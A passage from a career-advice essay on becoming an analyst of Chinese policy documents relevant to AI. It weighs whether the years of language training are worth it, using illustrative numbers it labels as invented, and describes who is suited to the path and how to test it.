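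The third objection is that training may take too long. A beginner who starts in January 2027 and needs four years to learn to read policy documents well will be ready at the end of 2030, just as the 15th Five-Year Plan runs out. By then, machines may do more of the work, or governments may have already made the most important decisions about AI.

As a rough calculation, suppose the yearly value of the work falls by 15 percent a year for those reasons, which is another invented figure. Over the next ten years, someone who needs four years of study would contribute about 40 percent as much as someone who can start today. Over a 40-year career, they would still contribute only about half as much. The objection is therefore strong for people starting from nothing, but it doesn't apply to people who already read Chinese. It is also weaker for people who would enjoy the language anyway or could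 use it in another career, since their study wouldn't be wasted if this one didn't work out.

### Who should consider it

The career is most worthwhile for someone who already reads formal Chinese, writes clear English, and knows how laws, budgets or AI systems work. Many Chinese graduates of Western universities fit this description. They would probably gain more from a year spent learning how a legislature or a regulator uses evidence than from further study of China. An offer from an employer whose reports officials already read strengthens the case further, because whether officials read their work is the factor most analysts find hardest to change.

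The career is also a reasonable choice for a student who is already two or three years into Chinese. They have done part of the most demanding training and can add courses in statistics or administrative law. 80,000 Hours thought in 2018 that work on China best suited people with an interest in the country and research skills in the humanities. Those skills help with disputed words and political slogans. But correcting the errors about spending required people who could work out what a budget line covered, so a student who dislikes numbers would be unprepared for some of the most useful work.

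This career is a weak option for an experienced engineer or lawyer with no Chinese, who would spend years learning the language to a level many others have already reached. It is also weak for anyone who wants only to translate, except perhaps on contract, and for anyone who needs a secure job in a particular city. People concerned mainly about the danger of advanced AI should compare it with working on that danger directly, especially if they would be unhappy in a career that will most likely produce a series of small corrections.

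Someone who is unsure can test the path before committing to it. 80,000 Hours suggests that beginners spend a month studying in China. Someone who already reads Chinese could instead spend that month answering questions from a policy office or newsroom, and count how often an answer changes what somebody writes.
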